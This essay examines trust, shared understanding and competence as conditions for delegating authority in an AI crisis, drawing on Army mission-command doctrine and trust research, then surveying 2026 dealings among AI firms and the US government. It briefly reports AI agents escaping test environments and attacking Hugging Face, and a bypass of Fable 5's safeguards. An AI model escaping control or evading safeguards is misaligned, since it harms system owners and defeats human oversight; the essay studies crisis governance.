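# Trust, shared understanding and competence as conditions for delegating authority in an AI crisis

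## What delegated authority is and what doctrine says it requires

Delegated authority is the right, given in advance, to decide and act without asking first. For example, suppose an engineer is on night duty at a company that trains large AI models. Several hundred AI agents (programs that write and run code to pursue a task on their own) are in the middle of a long training run, and she sees in the logs that some of them are sending requests to computers that belong to somebody else. She can stop the run at once, but that would throw away days of expensive computation, and the requests might turn out to be harmless. Or she can wake the people who own the run and wait for their approval while the agents carry on. She has delegated authority if the company told her beforehand that she may stop a run on her own judgment, and what a stop is for.

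An AI crisis is an event that AI systems cause or take part in, and in which serious harm may spread within hours or days, before normal decision procedures finish. Real events have come close to this. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

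Militaries have long considered who should decide when there is no time to ask. Their answer is mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and the limits, and subordinates decide how to act.

### Why armies delegate

Sharpe and Creviston (2015), in *Understanding mission command*, trace the idea of delegated authority to Prussia's defeats at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. A group of Prussian generals then studied why the French had moved so much faster. They concluded that Napoleon passed on his intentions and reasons quickly, and that his army tolerated junior officers who acted on their own. In 1837 Prussia wrote into its field regulations that an officer who could not carry out an order should act in line with its purpose. This was a large concession for an army that had run on strict obedience, since some officers were bound to misjudge what to do.

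The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) gives two main reasons for delegating. The first is that people in the middle of a fight often see what is happening better than headquarters does, and no plan covers everything they will meet. The second is that one person can neither know enough to make every important decision nor keep up with the number of them, so the situation changes while questions travel up the chain and back. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, had made the second point more sharply. He thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he has more than he can finish.

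Both reasons apply to the engineer. She is reading the logs while her director is asleep, and the agents would keep working during the ten minutes it took her to explain the situation. The argument from local knowledge has a limit, though, because she knows this run best but knows less than others about what is happening outside it. A security team may have already noticed the agents and be leaving them alone for an hour to trace what they have reached.

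Army doctrine handles that difficulty with two ideas. The first, commander's intent, is a short statement of the purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when plans fail. The U.S. Army tells commanders to write it themselves, deliver it face to face if they can, and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down will remember. It also limits what a subordinate may do on her own. An AI company's version might be "No agent of ours touches a system without its owner's agreement, and we would rather lose a run than break this rule." An engineer who remembers this can decide her case quickly.

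Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders, within the superior's intent, when the situation has changed. The subordinate follows her orders until she sees that they no longer fit. Then she considers whether acting would further the intent, and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If there is time, she reports and proposes a course of action. If she cannot reach anyone, or the chance will pass first, she acts and reports when she can. If she is unsure whether to call first or act on a fleeting opportunity, the Army's rule is that she should act, provided the intent covers it. Subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to behave this way, so an engineer who waited while the agents worked would have to justify waiting.

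A superior who delegates authority is still responsible for the result. The subordinate answers to the superior for how she used that authority. Commanders are also supposed to name in advance the decisions they keep for themselves.

### Three conditions and four practices

Paragraph 1-26 of the U.S. Army manual begins: "Mission command requires competent forces and an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding". The people concerned are commanders, their staffs and their subordinates. The paragraph closes with a list of seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. (A mission order gives the result wanted and leaves the method open.)

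The Army's seven principles are of two kinds, although the Army does not sort them. Four are practices that people can carry out at short notice. A commander can write a statement of intent, issue a mission order and decide to accept a risk within a day, and a subordinate can show initiative within an hour. The other three, competence, trust and shared understanding, are conditions. They are states of people and of the relations between them, and people have to build them before the crisis because nobody can become competent or gain the trust of new acquaintances just by deciding to.

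The Army's wording mostly supports this reading. Competence is the basis of mission command, and trust is essential, with few shortcuts to gaining it. Decentralized execution is impossible without shared understanding, which takes time to establish and is lost if people stop communicating. The division is imperfect, though, because shared understanding includes understanding what the superior wants, so someone must already have stated an intent. A few pages later, the Army also "requires" mission orders. Mission orders still differ in timing, because a headquarters that lacks one can draft it during the emergency.

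A superior who doubts a subordinate's competence will not delegate the decision, and a subordinate who expects blame will not make it. Two people who understand the situation differently can each act sensibly and still undo the other's work. Doctrine treats the level of control, meaning how much the superior decides and how much is left to subordinates, as adjustable. Commanders weigh training, trust and shared understanding, among other things, when they set it.

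Of the three conditions, competence is the newest on the Army's list of principles. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) listed six principles, all phrased as instructions, such as to create shared understanding and to accept prudent risk. Competence was not among them and came up only in passing, for instance where the Army counted a commander's expertise among the things that earn respect. In 2019 the Army put competence first on the list and added it to the definition of trust. The earlier edition defined mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners; the later one specifies confidence that the others are reliable and competent at their tasks. Two colleagues who have worked happily together for years but have never handled an emergency could meet the earlier definition, but would have a harder time meeting the later one.

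The Army's public explanation of the revision focused on terminology. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that "mission command" had caused confusion because it had come to mean a philosophy, a group of staff functions and the computer systems that support them. The new edition brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for the Army's particular approach to it. The article mentions simpler principles but does not single out competence.

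Other texts give different lists of principles. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper in April 2012, a month before the Army's older manual. As Sharpe and Creviston summarize it, he set out three principles for all the services: commander's intent, mission-type orders and decentralized execution. All three are practices. Dempsey did not list trust as a principle, but he did ask for leader training that would create a climate for more of it.

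The Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020), a paper by the staff directorate that trains joint headquarters, discusses empowerment only after trust and relationships, shared understanding, and guidance and intent, in that order. It treats competence as a basis for trust and quotes a senior officer who thinks subordinates may not yet have earned full trust in areas where they have not shown competence. NATO countries share an agreement on the command of allied land forces, which the Army's 2019 manual implements. British and Marine Corps doctrine have the same Prussian ancestry and also base decentralized decisions on trust and mutual understanding, though they use their own headings.

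So the number seven deserves little weight, but trust and shared understanding appear nearly everywhere, and competence appears either alongside trust or as part of it. Doctrine is drawn from practitioners' experience, and nobody has tested it by experiment. The historical cases in the opening chapter of the U.S. Army manual all ended well. In one, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, far from their drop zones. They formed small groups and attacked whatever enemy positions lay nearby, leading some German observers to report ten times their real number. The case illustrates initiative within a known purpose, but it doesn't show how often soldiers who act alone in this way make things worse.

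### Who would act in an AI crisis

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They control their models and training runs, so they can decide on their own to stop a run or withdraw a model. Each has an ordinary chain of employment, from the night engineer up to the chief executive and the board.

Safety institutes are government technical bodies that test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does research and testing. It is not a regulator and depends on developers for access. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence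 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Commerce Department also manages reviews of new models before their release. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report that relays Bloomberg, the reviews are based on an executive order of June 2026 and participation is voluntary.

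The newest actor is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. It answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and two outsiders, former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, also take part, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Curi places Wiles among the officials who have encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and Michael among those who fear regulation would slow developers down.

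The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from the meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. Michael leads the Force's work on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure and Ferguson on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's part bears most directly on an AI crisis, because he is to design the channel through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

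The Force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members' powers come from their other posts. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and he has already opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Clayton told CNBC that enforcement against wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. These powers can hold a company to account after harm has occurred, but they would not help anyone stop a run in the middle of the night.

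The Force's leaders have nonetheless warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies had no general duty to notify, however. The charter raises the question of whether the law should require developers to report breaches, but the administration had announced no such requirement by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. By the Force's meeting on 12 November, the emphasis had shifted towards inducements. Shorouk News reports that officials there urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents over the following twelve months to encourage firms to come forward.

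In late September, Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Stan notes that the accord has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The Force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

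### No common superior

The main difference between an army and this group of actors is that the group has no common superior who can write a commander's intent that binds them all. Any two soldiers have a superior who can state an intent for both and settle disputes between them. The engineer and her director have one too, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not, because they are competitors with separate boards. AISI answers to British ministers, while CAISI answers to the Commerce Department and lately, informally, to the White House as well. The president can direct his departments, but he needs a law that authorizes him to direct a company's night shift.

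The U.S. Army regards the legal power to enforce orders as one thing that distinguishes commanders from other leaders and managers. A company has a weaker form of this power because it can dismiss people. A safety institute and a developer usually have no such power over each other. Personal authority, which people grant to someone for experience, reputation and character, can still extend from one organization to the other.

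Militaries face a milder form of the problem when they work with civilian agencies and allies. In 2012 the U.S. Army distinguished between unity of command, where everyone has the same commander, and unity of effort, where separate organizations cooperate towards common objectives. The Joint Staff J7 paper says there is often no clear authority to rely on with such partners, and recommends finding common interests, building personal relationships, exchanging liaison officers and planning activities that support one another. That advice is sensible, but it is harder to follow when the partners are commercial rivals or one is investigating another.

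Delegated authority between organizations has to come from consent or from law. A developer could agree beforehand to suspend a model whenever an institute reports a certain kind of finding, or a legislature could give an agency the power to order the suspension. "Superior" and "subordinate" here mean only the party that gives the authority and the party that uses it, and the two might swap roles for a different decision.

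Responsibility is harder to place. In an army it stays with the commander who delegated. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports Clayton's position that a company answers for what its product does, including when AI agents break into other people's websites on their own. A developer therefore knows who will be blamed, but not who may decide what while the agents are still running, or whose word the others will take. An army could use an enforceable order to make up for a lack of trust, but an institute that a developer does not trust can only make a request. Trust, shared understanding and competence therefore matter more between these organizations than inside them. They need to be checked for each pair, since an engineer may have her director's full confidence while no official believes their company.

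## How mutual trust forms and lets subordinates act

When an engineer is about to stop a training run in the middle of the night, she and her colleagues depend on one another. Her director relied on her judgment when he gave her the authority to stop it. She relies on him to support her if stopping the run turns out to have been unnecessary. The security team relies on her because they may have to act on her word before they can check it. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual covers these kinds of reliance in six short paragraphs on mutual trust.

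### Trust downward, upward and sideways

Downward trust is a superior's confidence in a subordinate's judgment. It makes the superior more willing to delegate and to let the subordinate choose the method.

Subordinates' trust in their commander depends mostly on how he responds after they have acted. According to the Army, they are more willing to use their initiative if they believe that he trusts them and will support the outcome of their decisions. This is demanding, since some outcomes will be bad. The Army is also not quite consistent about how far his support should go. It says in one paragraph that he supports the outcome, in another that he supports "sound decisions", and in a third that he should underwrite good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes to war. A lieutenant who makes a good-faith mistake in combat might therefore not know whether his commander will support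 him.

Sideways trust is trust between neighbouring commanders who have no authority over each other. When one commander departs from the plan, those next to him adjust at once if they trust him, instead of waiting for headquarters to explain what he is doing. Without this trust, one unit's initiative can easily confuse the units around it.

The Army thinks people build trust slowly, through shared experience, and that soldiers must see a leader's values in action before they rely on them. It describes trust as reinforcing itself. Subordinates who see their commander support sound decisions become readier to act, and the commander gains confidence in them by watching them perform in uncertain situations. Training is the safest place to start, because the commander can let subordinates find their own solutions and step in only to prevent a serious problem. In ordinary work, subordinates can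 tell the commander what they intend to do and then do it unless he objects, which lets him see their judgment at little risk. Presumably distrust also reinforces itself, because subordinates who expect no support don't act, and their commander never learns whether their judgment is good.

### What people look for before they trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. A director can have this willingness for years, but he takes a risk only when he acts on it, for instance by letting an engineer stop runs on her own. In this model, he delegates if his trust in her is greater than the risk he sees in the situation. So he might let her stop a small run but not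 the company's largest one, even though he trusts her equally in both cases.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that three perceived qualities account for most of what makes a person seem trustworthy:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. An engineer who is excellent at diagnosing hardware faults has not yet shown that she can tell a harmless network request from an attack.
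- Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit to yourself.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the other person finds acceptable.

People also differ in propensity, their general readiness to trust others, which matters most when they know little about the person they are dealing with.

Downward trust seems to depend heavily on ability. Upward trust depends more on benevolence and integrity, because the engineer can infer little from the director's technical skill about whether he will defend her. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee deciding whether to tell a capable and honest manager about her own mistakes. If he has no attachment to her, he may use what she tells him to help the company at her expense, without violating his principles. They also point out that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss predictably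 punishes everyone who brings him bad news, his subordinates will keep it from him.

They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about a person's integrity from others but can see that person's benevolence only by dealing with them directly. A new engineer would therefore have to rely largely on her director's reputation.

The 1995 article is theoretical, and most of the evidence for its parts came later. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees of an organization for 14 months, during which it introduced an appraisal system that they found more acceptable. Their trust in top management rose through changes in how they perceived its ability, benevolence and integrity. This bears directly on upward trust, because many employees learn from appraisals how their employer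 treats mistakes. However, it was a single field study without random assignment, and it measured attitudes towards top management, not behaviour in an emergency.

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined 132 independent samples. They group the qualities into "can-do" (ability) and "will-do" (benevolence and integrity), and note that some earlier studies had not found separate effects for the two will-do qualities. Their results support most of the model, but not the assumption of many theorists that the three qualities and the propensity to trust affect what people do only by raising trust. These factors still helped to predict risk taking and job performance after the analysis allowed for trust. One reason is that people also become attached to an organization that treats them well, and work harder for it.

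Mayer and colleagues also acknowledge that their model describes one person's trust in another and does not explain how mutual trust develops. One would have to apply it twice, once to the engineer's trust in her director and once to the director's trust in her, and the two results could differ.

### What backing is worth to a subordinate

A small calculation makes the upward case clearer. Suppose the engineer believes that stopping the run is right with probability *q*. If she is right she gains *g*, which might be credit or just satisfaction. If she is wrong and the company does not back her, she loses *K*, which might be her bonus or her job. Let *s* be the probability that the company backs her if she is wrong, in which case the mistake costs her nothing. Assume for now that waiting for orders also costs her nothing. Then she acts if

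*qg* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*K*

The left side is her expected gain. The right side is the chance that she is both wrong and unsupported, multiplied by the loss she would then suffer. With *q* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and *K* = 10, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 2(1 − *s*), so she acts only if *s* is greater than 0.6. If she thinks the company is as likely to abandon her as to support her (*s* = 0.5), she will do nothing, even though she is right four times out of five.

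These numbers are made up, but it seems realistic for *K* to be much larger than *g*, because people in most workplaces seldom get much credit for averting a disaster. The table gives the value that *s* must exceed before she acts, for other values of *q* and *K*, with *g* still at 1.

| Chance that she is right (*q*) | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
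| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | acts without backing | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | acts without backing | acts without backing | 0.62 |

Better judgment can partly make up for weak backing. If training raises a subordinate's *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, with *K* at 10, the backing she needs in order to act falls from 0.6 to 0.1. But if a mistake could end her career, she will not act, even with excellent judgment, unless she is fairly sure of backing.

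Her decision depends on what she believes *s* to be, and that belief can change overnight. If the company dismisses a colleague who stopped a run in good faith, the engineers' estimate of *s* might drop from 0.7 to 0.5. None of them would then stop a run, even though they are as skilled as before.

Complete backing causes a different problem. If *s* is 1, the right side vanishes and she acts however unlikely she is to be right. The Army's talk of "sound" decisions and "good faith" mistakes makes sense in this light. A superior who wants both initiative and care should back a subordinate for deciding well on what she knew, even if it turned out badly, and should not promise to back her whatever she does. (He has his own risks to weigh before he delegates at all, which this calculation leaves out.)

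The weakest part of this model is its assumption that the subordinate faces no penalty for waiting. An Army field manual of 1941 promised more severe censure for inaction than for an error of judgment. If she expects a penalty of *w* for waiting, *w* is added to the left side of the inequality. With *w* = 1 in the original example, she acts once *s* exceeds 0.1. A superior can threaten a penalty in an afternoon instead of building trust, but the threat also makes her act on weaker grounds. If *s* is 0.6, she needs to be more than 80% sure that she is right without the threat, but only 60% sure with it.

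### Trust among strangers

People who meet for the first time in an emergency have no shared experience to draw on. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) used the term "swift trust" for what holds together temporary groups such as film crews, whose members start complicated work together immediately and then disperse. Members trust each other from the start, and withdraw that trust if someone lets them down. They relate to each other mainly through their roles. A camera operator assumes that the lighting technician understands lighting, because someone hired her to do it and her trade has standards.

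The Army describes something very similar in its last paragraph on trust. It says that trust can also come from a shared background, language and understanding of doctrine, and that these may be its only basis in some situations. Soldiers then assume that a new unit will work to the common standard until it proves otherwise. In large-scale combat, where units are regrouped often, the Army says commanders *must* assume a basic level of competence in new teams.

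This seems to conflict slightly with the Army's remark, five paragraphs earlier, that there are few shortcuts to trust. I think the two can be reconciled. Common training gives people reason to believe that a stranger can do a standard job, but much less reason to believe that he will use good judgment when the job stops being standard.

The Marine Corps may be the best military example. In *Joint Mission Command Implementation*, a student paper at the Air War College, Acord (2016) argues that the Marines have got closer to real mission command than the other services. One of his reasons is that they organize the same way for every mission, with air and ground forces under one commander, so a Marine can expect a stranger in the Corps to behave in familiar ways. Acord also disputes General Dempsey's view that trust is a habit people can learn, citing brain research to argue that nobody can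 choose to trust. He takes this research second-hand from a single survey, which seems a weak foundation, but his point about organization does not depend on it.

Swift trust is most useful toward subordinates and peers. A stranger's role gives others some reason to think he is able, but hardly any to think he will protect them if they make a mistake. In the calculation, common training gives people grounds for confidence in *q* but barely affects *s*. Swift trust also needs an institution that can vouch for the roles. Armies have schools and manuals for this, while an AI company and a government institute meeting in a crisis would have much less to rely on. Colquitt and colleagues expect that people's propensity to trust matters most when they don't know each other, so much would depend on the temperament of whoever was on duty.

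### Does trust improve results?

*Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 independent studies of ordinary teams, 7,763 in all, and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and how well it performed. Differences in trust therefore go with about 9% of the variation in performance (0.30 squared). This is a fairly large effect by the standards of the field, but it is far from showing that teams cannot function without trust.

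Success might produce trust rather than result from it, since people think well of colleagues they have won with. De Jong and colleagues found that the relationship between trust and performance held when they controlled for past performance, and also when they controlled for the team's trust in its leader. This makes it more plausible that trust improves performance, although studies of this kind cannot settle the question.

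The strength of the relationship between trust and team performance varied with how far members depended on each other's work, how unequal their authority was and how much their skills differed. ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of the research for managers, reports that trust mattered most in teams where a small group made the decisions, and least where people could work fairly independently. This makes the research harder to cite in support of mission command, which spreads decisions out. Perhaps trust matters more when a few people decide because the others are then most exposed. The finding concerns trust among teammates and performance in general, not whether subordinates need trust before they will use delegated authority.

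Other reviews also find that teams with more trust tend to perform better. Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* found an average correlation of 0.34 across 84 studies and 5,582 teams, or 0.40 after correcting for unreliable measurement, though results differed significantly from study to study. *Trust and performance in business teams* reports a large positive relationship across 55 studies. These reviews probably share many of their underlying studies, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reviews would be.

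A harder problem is that the studies may have measured different things and called them all trust, which may explain some of the variation between them. *Measuring team trust*, another review, counted 46 different measures in use.

Mayer and colleagues suggest measuring three things separately: how people rate the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity; how willing they say they are to be vulnerable; and what they actually do. Checking up on someone, for example, counts as behavior that shows low trust. They also want researchers to measure how risky people think the situation is, because a subordinate may trust her superior and still do nothing if *K* is very large. To learn its own *s*, a company could privately ask its engineers what they think would happen to someone who stopped a run and turned out to be wrong. It could then compare their answers with what happened to people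 who had done so.

### An army that preaches trust

The U.S. Army has promoted mission command for years, but its own leaders have doubted that trust is strong there. *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* (Voss, 2019) reports that General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". General Mark Milley, then chief of staff, admitted that the Army preached mission command but did not necessarily practise it day to day. Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead and build trust.

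*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how mandatory training undermined honesty in the Army. The two Army War College professors talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Headquarters was demanding more than anyone could do. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. In 2012, the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found that companies preparing to deploy could not complete all their requirements at any of them.

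Officers rarely felt able to report that they had fallen short, so they claimed to have met the requirements. Some squads had their cleverest member take an online course nine times, once for each man. One captain reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if anyone ordered him to move them. Staff officers in the Pentagon knew that such figures were wrong, and one admitted to sending in false figures in an earlier post.

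The same calculation applies to telling the truth, which is also risky. An officer who admits a failure makes himself vulnerable, and if he expects no support from his commander, he will keep quiet. His commander then has less reason to trust subordinates, because he cannot believe their reports and so loses one of his main ways of finding out who is competent.

Wong and Gerras relied on conversations, so they cannot say how common this behaviour was. Officers told them of similar behaviour in Iraq and Afghanistan, which suggests that it was not confined to routine paperwork. Some units did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a slide presentation. Some companies returned fire without accurate coordinates, and others in the battalion knew and said nothing. Soldiers there may have trusted each other a great deal and used that trust to hide what they did from their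 superiors.

They also warn about measuring trust by survey. In a poll of more than 20,000 Army members, 93% said the Army's values, which include honour and integrity, fitted well with their own.

Eitan Shamir's book *Transforming Command*, which Army officer Ryan Orsini summarizes in The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, identifies two gaps that open when an army borrows mission command from the Prussians. The army adopts only the parts of the idea that suit its own culture, and then its everyday practice drifts from its written doctrine. Orsini adds a gap in trust, and distinguishes a soldier's trust in his own unit from his trust that the Army as a whole will let the unit work this way. The Army can destroy this institutional trust even where a good commander has earned his soldiers' trust in the unit. Orsini's claim that institutional trust matters most rests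 on research about citizens' trust in the state, which may not apply to soldiers.

Technology has made the drift toward central control easier. Orsini notes that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were widely dispersed, yet commanders kept control at the centre because they could see so much from there. Captain Benjamin Daniels, writing in the U.S. Army's special operations journal in 2025, complains that constant connection tempts senior officers to interfere in fights they do not understand. He wants commanders to treat trust as the default, not as a reward for flawless performance. Mayer and colleagues cite older research that suggests people who are watched closely may take it as a sign of distrust and behave worse, which then seems to justify the watching.

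This record does not by itself refute the Army's claim that mission command requires trust. A condition can be necessary even if people rarely meet it, just as running a marathon requires fitness that few people have. To refute the claim, one would need cases where subordinates used delegated authority readily and well without trusting their superiors. The American record looks more like the reverse, since Acord observes that commanders go back to prescribing what their subordinates should do when a precondition for mission command is missing. This is roughly what one would expect if the doctrine were right.

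No evidence could count against this defence if defenders of the doctrine blame every failure on a lack of trust and credit every success to its presence. To avoid this, they would have to measure trust beforehand, which the military writers discussed here did not do. The calculation also suggests that "requires" is too strong. A subordinate who is 95% sure she is right, and who would lose ten times as much by being wrong as she would gain by being right, would act with no backing at all. It seems defensible to claim only that the need for trust grows with the subordinate's doubt and with the losses from being wrong. Both are likely to be high in an AI crisis.

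## Trust between AI companies, safety institutes and governments in 2026

Officials and AI executives rarely say candidly how far they trust each other, so their actions when something is at stake are better evidence. The remedy for distrust depends on which of the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model is in doubt. For example, a test can demonstrate a company's ability, but it won't persuade an official that the company means well.

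### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic worked well with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) until late 2025. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Department vetted the company for 18 months, cleared it for classified work and then awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Department had not treated these limits as a security risk.

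In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

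On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

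The Department designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In the California case, government lawyers had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after the military installed it. After they backed away from this claim, their remaining argument was that the Department could not "trust" a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

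The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law does not require a bad motive. It was enough that the Department could reasonably fear Claude would refuse a task during an operation. The evidence was that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. The Centers for Disease Control had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem.

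The dispute was about integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Anthropic kept to its principles under heavy pressure, but the Department found those principles unacceptable in a supplier. Nobody involved doubted that Anthropic was good at building models. More meetings would probably not have helped, since each side understood the other's position quite well.

Anthropic and the Department also had to take each other's word. Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means or see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Department's promise to observe them. The Department could not look inside the model to rule out a refusal at a bad moment. Its lawyers conceded that this was also true of any other company's model.

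Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Despite this public criticism, Michael is to design the warning channel for the Super Intelligence Force, which Anthropic would use to report an escape by its agents. Yet the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so it still trusted the product.

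Anthropic's lawsuit against the government shows some trust as well as distrust, because the company is unlikely to have sued unless it expected the government to obey a court. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is also ambiguous evidence, because investigating companies is the commission's job. Still, a company under investigation will want its lawyers to review a warning before sending it, which delays the warning.

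### The export-control letter of 12 June 2026

Relations had improved in the spring. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The company gave it only to selected organizations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers caught up.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in consultation with security agencies, and that officials approved a list of 111 more organizations. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off quickly when asked, but the longer list had already damaged trust. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export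 controls before Anthropic's next release.

That release came on 9 June. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with the White House about something else, and officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

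An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic did not comply in that time. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports, from a copy that Bloomberg saw, that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) links the 90 minutes to this letter, but according to the Anthropic source they relate to the phone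 call more than four hours earlier.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might well have needed some of them to repair the fault.

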